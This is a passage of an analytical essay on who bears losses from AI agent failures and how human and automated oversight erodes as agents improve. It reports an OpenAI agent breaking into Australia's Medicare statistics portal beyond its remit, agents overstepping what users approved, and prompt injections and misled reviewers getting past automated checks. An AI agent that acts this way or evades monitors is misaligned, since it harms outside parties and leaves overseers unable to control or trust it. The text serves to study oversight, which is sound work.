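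Htin's own proposals are more convincing than the claim that operating an AI system automatically becomes a breach. Under them, deployers would have to train overseers on failures and design the overseer's job around what people can do. For example, a judge might have to write down their reasoning before seeing an AI system's risk score. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer had been negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor and report failures.

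The presumption would help the injured tenant, who has no access to the agent's records or design. But protecting developers that follow a standard could reward them more for their paperwork than for the quality of their agents. This risk would be greater if the standard required only proof that the company had appointed overseers, rather than evidence of how often they catch failures.

### What contracts and insurance do

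A deployer's protection against its vendor depends mostly on a contract the vendor wrote. Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Many also require the customer to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues over how the customer used the product.

An agent's fees bear little relation to the harm it can cause. An agent that costs $24,000 a year might issue $2 million in mistaken refunds, and under a cap of one year's fees the customer would recover at most 1.2% of that. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms.

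Vendors offer some indemnities, but often for risks other than an agent's mistakes. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers if a copyright holder sued them over the output of its AI assistants. That promise doesn't cover a customer whose agent deletes a database or closes a gas report.

A deployer can also buy insurance, but an ordinary policy may not cover AI failures. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer can add them to a general liability policy, which normally covers claims for injury and property damage. Because the exclusions are optional, a deployer has to read its own policy to know whether it is covered.

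Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy suits an agent whose accuracy suddenly drops, but it may not pay for residual failures. If the insurer and the deployer expected an agent to get 2% of cases wrong, and it does, the agent has performed as expected and the deployer bears the losses from those errors.

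Htin hopes insurers will encourage safety by charging careful companies less. This works if a safeguard lowers the premium by more than it costs. To set such premiums, an insurer needs to know how often agents fail and which safeguards help, but silent failures rarely appear in its claims data.

### The Medicare breach: harm to an outsider

Contracts and insurance also do little for outsiders who never agreed to deal with an agent. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was both vendor and deployer, and Services Australia had no chance to limit or supervise the agent.

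OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

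This was a silent failure for almost two months. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the delay and how OpenAI gave notice unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

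Services Australia's security staff then had to confirm the flaw, investigate what had happened and strengthen the system, partly overnight. Several other government bodies took part in a review of the incident. The flaw was in a government website, so the staff would have had to fix it whoever had reported it. But OpenAI's agent created the extra work of the investigation, which public employees had to do.

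The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself was spending more than $500,000 a day on a wider review of its agents' past activity and had notified more than 100 organisations. At that rate, a month of review would cost more than $15 million. If 100 organisations each spent 200 hours investigating, that would add 20,000 hours of work outside OpenAI. OpenAI publicly apologised and set up an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

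Criminal law doesn't fit such cases well. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), mentioned unauthorised access to restricted data as an offence that might apply. But an agent is not a legal person and can't have criminal intent. A prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the people or company behind it, which is very difficult if they didn't direct or foresee what it did. The Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

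An Australian government review suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent" harm. It would apply to a company that failed to take reasonable steps to stop an AI model it developed from behaving harmfully. A prosecutor could then focus on the company's safeguards instead of its intentions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations, although the one about this offence is only that officials consider it. The government also plans a new regulator that could penalise companies that don't report incidents quickly.

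These proposals could deter failures and reveal them sooner, but a fine goes to the state and doesn't repay the hospital or small business whose website an agent breaks into. Such victims might sue for negligence. But if their only loss is staff time spent investigating, many courts would be reluctant to award compensation, because negligence law in English-speaking countries often doesn't cover purely financial losses caused by a stranger.

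### How much of the loss reaches the deployer

In the gas example, the deployer's share can vary widely for the same failure. The table assumes that the tenant recovers in full whenever someone is liable, that insurance has a $10,000 deductible (the part the policyholder pays), and that the insurer recovers nothing from the vendor.

| Situation | Tenant bears | Housing company bears | Vendor or insurer bears | Housing company's share |
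|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant can't prove that anyone is liable | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Housing company is negligent and has no indemnity or insurance | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | 100% |
| Housing company is negligent; vendor covers one year's fees | $0 | $176,000 | $24,000 | 88% |
| Housing company is negligent but insured | $0 | $10,000 | $190,000 | 5% |
| Vendor alone is liable for a defective product | $0 | $0 | $200,000 | 0% |

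The average share is lower still because many victims never claim. If 100 passengers had each lost C$650.88 by following the advice of Air Canada's chatbot and only Moffatt had claimed, the airline would have paid about 1% of the total loss. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat and pursued the matter for 15 months. Someone who lost the same amount without keeping a record would have had a much weaker case.

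The deployer's share also rises if an insurer raises its premium after a claim, customers leave, or regulators impose fines. OpenAI's spending on its review suggests that these pressures can matter more than compensation when a failure becomes public. They are weakest for silent failures, where the victim may not know an agent was involved.

A deployer's incentive to prevent harm depends on the share of the loss it expects to bear. If the housing company in the earlier example expects to bear 88% of the $10,000 annual loss, a check that costs $4,000 and prevents 80% of that loss saves the company about $7,000. If it expects to bear only 5%, the same check saves it $400, so the company loses money by protecting its tenants.

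## When deployers reduce human oversight

A deployer that bears only a small share of the loss from failures has little reason to pay someone to look for them. Even a deployer that bears the whole loss may stop paying once the agent rarely fails. As an agent improves, each check finds fewer failures on average but takes just as long. At some level of reliability, checking costs more than the losses it prevents, and a deployer that compares the two will cut it.

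The number of failures reviewers catch can fall faster than the failure rate, because people also catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer. For the hypothetical reviewer who follows Bayes' rule, reducing the failure rate from 10% to 1% cuts the number of failures caught by a factor of about 46.

The argument assumes that the agent keeps doing the same work, but deployers may give a reliable agent more important tasks. If failures become ten times rarer but each costs ten times as much, a reviewer who catches the same share of them is worth as much as before. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that the value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, based on freelance marketplace prices for similar work. Failures in more valuable work are probably costlier, but a 27% increase would offset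 only a small improvement in reliability.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the share of actions that would cause a failure, d the share of those failures that the reviewer catches, s the share of the loss that the deployer bears, L the size of the loss, and c the cost of one check. Checking pays for the deployer when

p × d × s × L > c.

Suppose one action in 1,000 would cause a $50,000 loss. Without checks, the expected loss is $50 per action. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

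| Who checks | Share of failures caught | Value per check if the deployer bears the whole loss | Value per check if it bears 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 13.6% | $6.80 | $2.04 |
| An automated check alone | 89% | $44.50 | $13.35 |
| A person added to the automated check | 0.57% more | $0.28 | $0.09 |

The last row is low because the automated check missed only 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those.

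If a reviewer costs $90 an hour, a ten-second glance costs $0.25 and a two-minute check costs $3. When a person is the only safeguard, a deployer that bears the whole loss would pay for either. One that bears 30% of the loss would pay only for the glance, even though the two-minute check prevents more harm than it costs. Once the automated check is running, the glance saves the first deployer barely more than it costs, and saves the second less than it costs.

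The testers may have read quickly, and a person who spent two minutes on each command would probably catch more than 13.6%. But even a perfect reviewer could add only the 11% of dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, catching all of those is worth at most $5.51 a check, which covers two minutes of the reviewer's work. Below a rate of about one in 1,800, the review costs more than it is worth.

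False alarms also cost money, and Anthropic didn't report how many occurred in the experiment. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, that rate means about five false alarms for every dangerous action stopped. Most cost little, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

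The same version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history. Anthropic conceded that, for someone who already approves every action carefully, switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards.

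### What the formula leaves out

An average loss can hide a rare but very large one. Suppose 99 of every 100 failures cost $500 and the other costs $5 million, for an average of about $50,000. The large failure would bankrupt a deployer with $1 million in assets, so the deployer should spend more to prevent it than the average alone would justify. But bankruptcy also limits the deployer's loss to at most a fifth of the $5 million, and the people it harmed would bear the rest.

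Deployers can partly solve this by applying the formula separately to each kind of action. If one action in 1,000 on a company's live database would cause a $5 million loss, adding human review to the automated check is worth about $28 per action, even at the testers' low catch rate. Adding it for actions on a scratch file is worth almost nothing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

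The formula also treats each failure as a separate event. An agent that misunderstands a refund policy may make the same mistake in 500 accounts, and a reviewer who notices it once can prevent the rest. If the reviewer checks a random 1% of the accounts and catches 13.6% of the mistakes in them, the chance of catching at least one is about 49%. Reviewing a small random sample can therefore be worthwhile even when reviewing every account costs more than it saves, although the reviewer may find the mistake too late for many customers.

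A second reviewer adds less protection when it tends to miss the same failures as the first. The testers did worst on the commands that the automated check missed, so adding them helped even less than their overall catch rate suggests. An automated check may also share blind spots with the agent it supervises, particularly if the same company trained both. The experiment couldn't measure this because the researchers wrote the dangerous commands themselves.

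Attackers make the failure rate unpredictable. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Once attackers find wording that gets past an automated check, they can reuse it against every company that relies on that check.

In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's check missed 12% of synthetic attacks before improvements and 7% after. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections for Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automated reviewer. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so the true success rate could be as high as about 4%. The Claude models also resisted nearly every attack without the check, so the test is weak evidence of how much the check helps.

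People who watch an agent correct its ordinary mistakes as well as catching disasters. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports why 203 developers who use coding agents intervene. About 65% did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A deployer that removes people because they catch few dangerous commands could also lose these other corrections, along with the practice that keeps people's skills up.

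### Why people may try less as the AI improves

Reviewers catch more failures when they put in more effort, but a better AI can give them less reason to do so. In a 2020 model, the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans examined whether an organisation should give the final decision to a person or an AI. The AI's choices serve the organisation's interests more closely than a person's, but people have little reason to investigate a case if their findings can't change the outcome. An organisation that needs a person's effort may therefore let that person decide, and may even prefer a less reliable AI. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* gives the example of human resources managers who put less work into finding outstanding candidates.

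A simplified example shows how a better AI can lead to worse decisions. A loan officer gets $100 for each correct decision. Investigating a case corrects 80% of the AI's mistakes, but it takes effort that the officer values at $4. If the AI is right 94% of the time, investigating raises the officer's expected reward by $4.80, so the officer investigates and 98.8% of decisions are correct. If the AI improves to 96%, investigating adds only $3.20, which is less than the effort is worth, so the officer stops and only 96% of decisions are correct. The AI would have to reach 98.8% on its own to match the original accuracy.

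Small differences between people can matter a lot here, as Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show in a related model. If the AI is right 94% of the time, a second officer who can correct 60% of its mistakes would gain only $3.60 by investigating, so they wouldn't do it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers workers who misjudge the AI. If it is right 90% of the time but the first officer believes the figure is 96%, the officer stops investigating when the bank badly needs them to continue.

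In a 2022 experiment that Dell'Acqua describes in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. Those who had a better AI judged the applications less accurately than those who had a worse one. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes from these results that the firm would have gained more by removing the recruiters from this task than by making them pay attention. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time by itself, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time.

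Collins is probably right about simple predictions, where the AI is better than the person and someone can score the answers. The argument is weaker where people know something the AI doesn't, such as what a customer agreed to on the phone.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people try less when the AI seems confident. In its analysis, the best policy automates the cases in which the AI is confident and gives the uncertain ones to people. This policy lets a deployer cut oversight selectively, but it works only if the AI's confidence is a good predictor of its mistakes.

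### Why paying for attention gets expensive

A deployer could try to pay people to stay attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

Suppose an agent's output is wrong with probability p, and a careful check, which takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, catches and corrects 80% of failures. The deployer pays the reviewer a reward for every correct output. Checking raises the chance of a correct output by 0.8p, so the reward has to be at least $1/(0.8p) to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer.

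| Failure rate (p) | Reward needed per correct output | Expected loss the check prevents (L = $50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $12.50 | $4,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $125 | $400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,250 | $40 |

At one failure in 1,000 outputs, the deployer would have to pay $1,250 per output for a check that takes $1 of effort and prevents $40 of loss. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure rate. More complicated schemes can slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as failures become rarer if it depends only on whether outputs are correct.

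This result doesn't cover the many deployers who can also see whether the agent or the reviewer made an output correct. A company that keeps the agent's original output could pay the reviewer $1,250 for each confirmed correction and nothing for other outputs. An attentive reviewer makes 0.8 corrections per 1,000 outputs at this failure rate, so the bounty averages $1 per output. But at 240 outputs a day, the reviewer would earn a bounty only about once a week. If the agent became 100 times more reliable, the bounty would have to rise to $125,000 to keep the same average, and few people would accept a job that paid about once every two working years.

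Yin and colleagues propose bonuses for catching planted failures. If the deployer plants failures in 2% of outputs and pays $62.50 for each one caught, careful checking again earns the reviewer an average of $1 per output, however reliable the agent becomes. The method works only if reviewers cannot tell planted failures from real ones.

Bastani and Cachon expect that some companies will instead delay using better AI, choose a less reliable system, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. A company could also keep its reviewers but stop expecting careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model this choice. If minimal effort still produces a good result with probability q, an employer that wants careful work has to pay at least

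(cost of careful effort − cost of minimal effort) / (1 − q)

for each good result. With costs of $30 and $20 and q at 90%, that is $100. If AI cuts the costs to $25 and $5, careful work becomes easier, but minimal effort becomes easier still, and the required pay doubles to $200. The employer may then settle for a low-paid job that demands little. Applied to oversight, this would leave a person in the approval process who has no reason to read what they approve.

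These are theoretical models in which people respond only to money. Professional pride, fear of blame and concern for customers could keep reviewers careful for longer.

### What users of coding agents do

The most detailed records of how people oversee agents come from Claude Code. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

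Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but this supervision is much less frequent than approving each step. Claude takes about ten actions per turn on average, so users who interrupt 9% of turns step in about once every 110 actions.

The figures also compare different people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the figures in February 2026 averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and they may interrupt it more because they attempt harder tasks.

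Less intervention can also mean the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 97% for permission requests, up from an earlier 93%. If the company measured both the same way, the rejection rate may have fallen by more than half. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

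The automated check therefore adds a safeguard for people who had bypassed all checks, but it replaces their own review for people who had read each request. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make the check the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans. Its published evidence covers only Claude Code, and users of the other apps may face different failures.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second AI agent reviews its requests to act outside it. With this check, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than when a person reviews these requests.

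In OpenAI's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need review. The reviewing agent approves 713 and rejects 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections and asks the user about the other 3. A person would need two hours to review all 720 requests at ten seconds each. With only three, the person has time to think about each one but never sees the 713 approvals, where any mistakes by the reviewing agent would be.

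The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which Codex went too far. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI didn't test people on the same cases, so we don't know whether people would catch more. They also warn that testers misled the reviewing agent into approving commands. By April, most of OpenAI's own use of the Codex desktop app, measured by text processed, relied on this check.

Independent data show that people still supervise the results. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected coding sessions from developers who chose to make them public. These developers interrupted the agent in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they told it to correct something. They did this just as often when the agent was writing nearly all the code. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted the agent. In Anthropic's own data, the agent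 had asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

Developers supervising an agent may complain when a button doesn't work but miss failures that are harder to see, such as security flaws. In *SWE-chat*, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 when the developer and agent wrote it together.

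Developers who review an agent's code carefully also don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind this way, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom didn't make up for it with more safeguards. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, hurried and suspicious ones.

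Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports low supervision in 83% of the longest turns but only 9% of short ones, a gap that is mostly a result of its definitions. Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, measured supervision as the share of a turn in which a person was active, and a turn ends when the person steps in. Long turns would therefore show little supervision even if the person watched the screen throughout.

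Comparable data from other sectors are scarce, partly because software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions that customers run through Anthropic's API. Across all these actions, people appeared to be involved in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Oversight seems to be least common where the work is hardest to check. Only 0.8% of all the actions looked irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight such actions daily.

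### Do incidents and outside pressure restore oversight?

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who had only heard of problems were more careful, though a serious failure should make people more careful by raising their estimate of how often failures happen or how harmful they are. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents.

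Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Enthusiastic users may hear more news about agents and also trust them more, and the adjustment may not fully account for this. The survey also didn't separate developers who had suffered a loss from those who had only read about one, and personal losses may well have more effect.

Companies sometimes add human review after their own failures. Amazon reportedly required extra reviews after its outages in March 2026, but only for 90 days. Waymo, however, responded to the San Francisco power cut by making its cars less dependent on human confirmation. An incident can lead to less oversight if the human check was part of the problem.

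Even when an incident makes people more careful, the effect may fade quickly. Suppose a company estimates its agent's failure rate with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of actions before dividing. After 10,000 actions without a failure, the estimate is about 1 in 10,000. One failure doubles it to about 1 in 5,000. After another 10,000 actions without a failure, it returns to about 1 in 10,000. If the agent took ten months to perform the first 10,000 actions but now performs 5,000 a month, the estimate returns to its earlier level in two months.

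Outside pressure could last longer, because it doesn't depend on the company's own estimate of the risk. But the known cases only partly support this. The Finance Sector Union got the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to reverse 45 job cuts. The reversal kept staff to answer customers but didn't require anyone to check the bot's work. After complaints about quality, Klarna promised that customers could always reach a person, but it continued to automate.

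Regulators can require oversight directly, as the EU's AI Act is due to do for high-risk systems, but a badly designed rule could backfire. Anthropic opposes requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company profits when agents run for longer, but the testers' results support its argument. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted the automated check because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks altogether.

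A rule could instead require deployers to show how many planted failures their overseers catch. Deployers would then have to give overseers enough time to do the job, and regulators could see whether oversight was weakening as the memory of an incident faded.

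## Escalation: when and how an agent should hand over to a person

A deployer can send people only the cases where their help is most useful, rather than asking them to check every action. Whether this works depends on five choices about the hand-over.

| Choice | Examples | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Low confidence; a blocked action; an angry customer | A confident mistake triggers nothing |
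| How early it happens | Before work starts; after several failed attempts | Too early wastes a person's time; too late leaves damage to repair |
| Who receives it | The user; a specialist; whoever is free | The person lacks the right knowledge, or nobody is there |
| What context comes with it | A question; a summary; a full log | The person starts from scratch or inherits the agent's misunderstanding |
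| What authority and time the person has | Power to stop, undo or refund; ten minutes to think | The person can only click "approve" |

The last choice overlaps with the four conditions of oversight that Passi and Singh describe, since someone who understands a failure still needs the power and time to act on it.

### When a hand-over is worth its cost

An agent should hand a case to a person when

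p × L × r > c + w.

Here p is the estimated chance that the agent will fail, L is the loss if it does, and r is the share of those failures that a person would rescue. On the other side, c is the cost of the person's time, and w is the loss from making other cases wait for scarce attention.

Suppose an agent handles refund disputes, a failure costs $60, and staff would rescue 80% of failures. Each dispute takes six minutes of staff time, which costs $6. When nobody else is waiting, w is zero, and the agent should hand over any dispute it has more than a 12.5% chance of getting wrong (6 ÷ (0.8 × 60)).

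In a busy hour, one more hand-over may make 20 other customers each wait six minutes longer. If each extra minute costs the company 15 cents in lost business, w is $18 and the threshold rises to 50%. The agent would hand over a dispute with a 30% chance of failure in the quiet hour but keep it in the busy one.

A company that bears only 30% of the $60 loss has a threshold of about 42% in the quiet hour. In the busy hour it would never hand over, even if the agent were certain to fail.

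Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best policy has this form when an agent shares a limited pool of experts. The threshold depends on how many cases are already waiting, and once the queue is full the agent has to answer however unsure it is. Some companies already do something similar. The restaurant-booking service OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate when staff are short, according to Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*

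Raising the escalation threshold when staff are busy shortens the queue, but some of the cases no longer escalated will fail without anyone noticing. A deployer could limit the harm by recording every case that the usual threshold would have sent to a person and having staff check those cases once the rush is over.

The rule also assumes that a person never spoils a case the agent would have got right. If that can happen, the deployer should compare the agent's chance of success with the person's. If both are 90%, handing over does not make success more likely.

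### Three methods for choosing cases

With selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off. Researchers judge it by its coverage (the share of cases it answers) and its risk (the error rate among those answers). Raising the cut-off normally lowers both.

Learning to defer also takes the person's abilities into account. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of being right about both a billing error and a legal complaint. The available staff get 95% of billing errors right but only 60% of legal complaints. Selective prediction would treat the two cases alike, but a system that has learned to defer would hand over only the billing error. In the standard version, developers train the predictor and the deferral rule together on past cases with known answers.

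Conformal prediction starts from a target success rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A person might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists several possible next steps and assigns a confidence to each.

The researchers first collected 400 example situations in which they knew the right step, and scored each as 1 minus the model's confidence in that step. For a success rate of at least 1 − ε with N examples, the basic method uses the score ranked ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ from lowest to highest as its cutoff. For a target of 85%, that is the 341st of the 400 scores. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option in which the model has at least 20% confidence. If the model has 55% confidence in the plastic bowl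 and 30% in the metal one, the robot keeps both and asks the person to choose. If only one option remains, it acts.

This works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because the examples show how much confidence the right answer tends to get. With a poor model, more options stay in the set and the robot asks for help more often. In the experiments, the robots needed 10% to 24% less help than with the comparison methods.

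The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples and the person answers correctly. It is also an average, so a robot could meet an 85% target while failing nearly every time in some rare kind of situation. The method controls the error rate but not the number of requests for help, so a deployer with a small team may not have enough people to answer the requests needed to meet its target.

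### Do agents know when they will fail?

All of these methods need a signal that separates likely failures from likely successes. An agent that is always 30 percentage points too confident can still provide one, because the deployer can subtract the 30 points. But if an agent is equally confident when it fails and when it succeeds, no confidence threshold will separate the two.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found both problems in three models working on 100 difficult coding tasks. A second agent built on the same model saw the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

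| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Chance of ranking a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better (62%, 53% and 64%). This may be because a plausible-looking solution is reassuring, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Estimates made during the work usually fell as the run went on, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An alarm triggered by falling confidence would therefore have sent people many runs that were going well.

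Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident. For the GPT model, this only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, which a deployer could have done by subtracting a fixed amount from each. For the other two models, estimates seemed to fall more for failures than for successes, though this too could be chance.

These models are now old, and newer ones may judge themselves better, although Rabanser and colleagues found only mixed progress.

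Models also differ in how much risk they accept. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) asked eight models to predict decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and gave them a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases when accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. If a mistake is four times as bad as a hand-over, a model should hand over cases when accuracy is below 75% (1 − 1/4), so GPT-5-mini escalated far too little and GPT-5-nano too much. A deployer that replaces one model with another could therefore double its staff's workload or nearly eliminate it without changing any instructions.

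Training one small model to calculate the expected costs step by step made its choices almost perfect, even on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on. But the hint gave the model the accuracy figure it needed for the calculation. Without the hint, the model made up a figure, and about 84% of its choices were right. The training taught it how to use a probability of failure, which is easier than estimating one.

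An agent may also fail to notice that it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026), tested this with 300 coding and database tasks. The researchers removed or blurred three to five necessary details in each task, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. Agents could ask a simulated person for the missing or unclear details. Four leading models completed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the details, but only 4% to 24% when they had to work out what to ask.

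On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. The fall in success overstates the problem for ordinary work, because the researchers chose details that nobody could guess and a task failed if the agent missed even one. Scale AI also sells training data, so it benefits if developers decide their models need to learn this skill.

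They do seem able to learn it. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model when its confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to below 12.

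The trained model could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was poor at distinguishing failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. If larger agents are similar, deployers will find it easier to send certain kinds of task to people from the start than to get a warning midway that an attempt is failing.

### Handing over early or late

An agent that waits learns more about whether it needs help. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, models this as an optimal-stopping problem. If an agent could only choose between handing over now and finishing alone, it should hand over when its chance of success is below

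q − γ/L + k/L,

where q is the helper's chance of success, γ is the cost of the hand-over, L is the loss from a wrong answer, and k is the cost of the agent's remaining work. With a 90% helper, a $6 hand-over, a $60 loss and $3 of work left, the threshold is 85%.

The agent can also take one more step before deciding whether to hand over. That step may settle the matter, so the best policy is often to hand over later than this formula implies. Shaikh's helper, however, is a stronger AI model that is always available. A person may take an hour to reply, and a customer may lose patience while the agent gathers evidence, as at Taobao, where emotional escalations came late and went badly. Waiting is also a poor idea just before an irreversible action.

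An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early. Suppose a purchasing agent needs to know the longest delivery time its manager will accept, the manager takes 30 minutes to reply, and the agent has 40 minutes of price comparisons that don't depend on the answer. Asking before it starts the comparisons saves the agent 30 minutes of idle time, because the reply arrives while it is still working.

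The agent could also search old orders for the answer, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it's there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% if the first fails, and the third 14% if both fail. In the model by Wang, Liu and Wang, agents can keep searching after they ask a question, and can withdraw it if they find the answer.

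When several agents share one person, no agent can work out its best choice alone, because which question the person should answer first depends on what the other agents need. In simulations, a method for coordinating the agents cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simpler rules. The simulations assumed that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know how likely each search is to succeed.

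### What the person receives

An agent handing over a task should state what the user asked for, what it has already changed, and what the person has to decide. A full log contains all this but often takes too long to read. A summary is quicker to read, but an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its summary.

Anthropic gives the automated check for its coding agent the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue that a dangerous action was safe. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the check worse at catching the agent when it went too far. Human reviewers may respond differently from the automated check, but it seems sensible to show them the original request and the exact action before the agent's explanation.

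### Automated checks that call a person last

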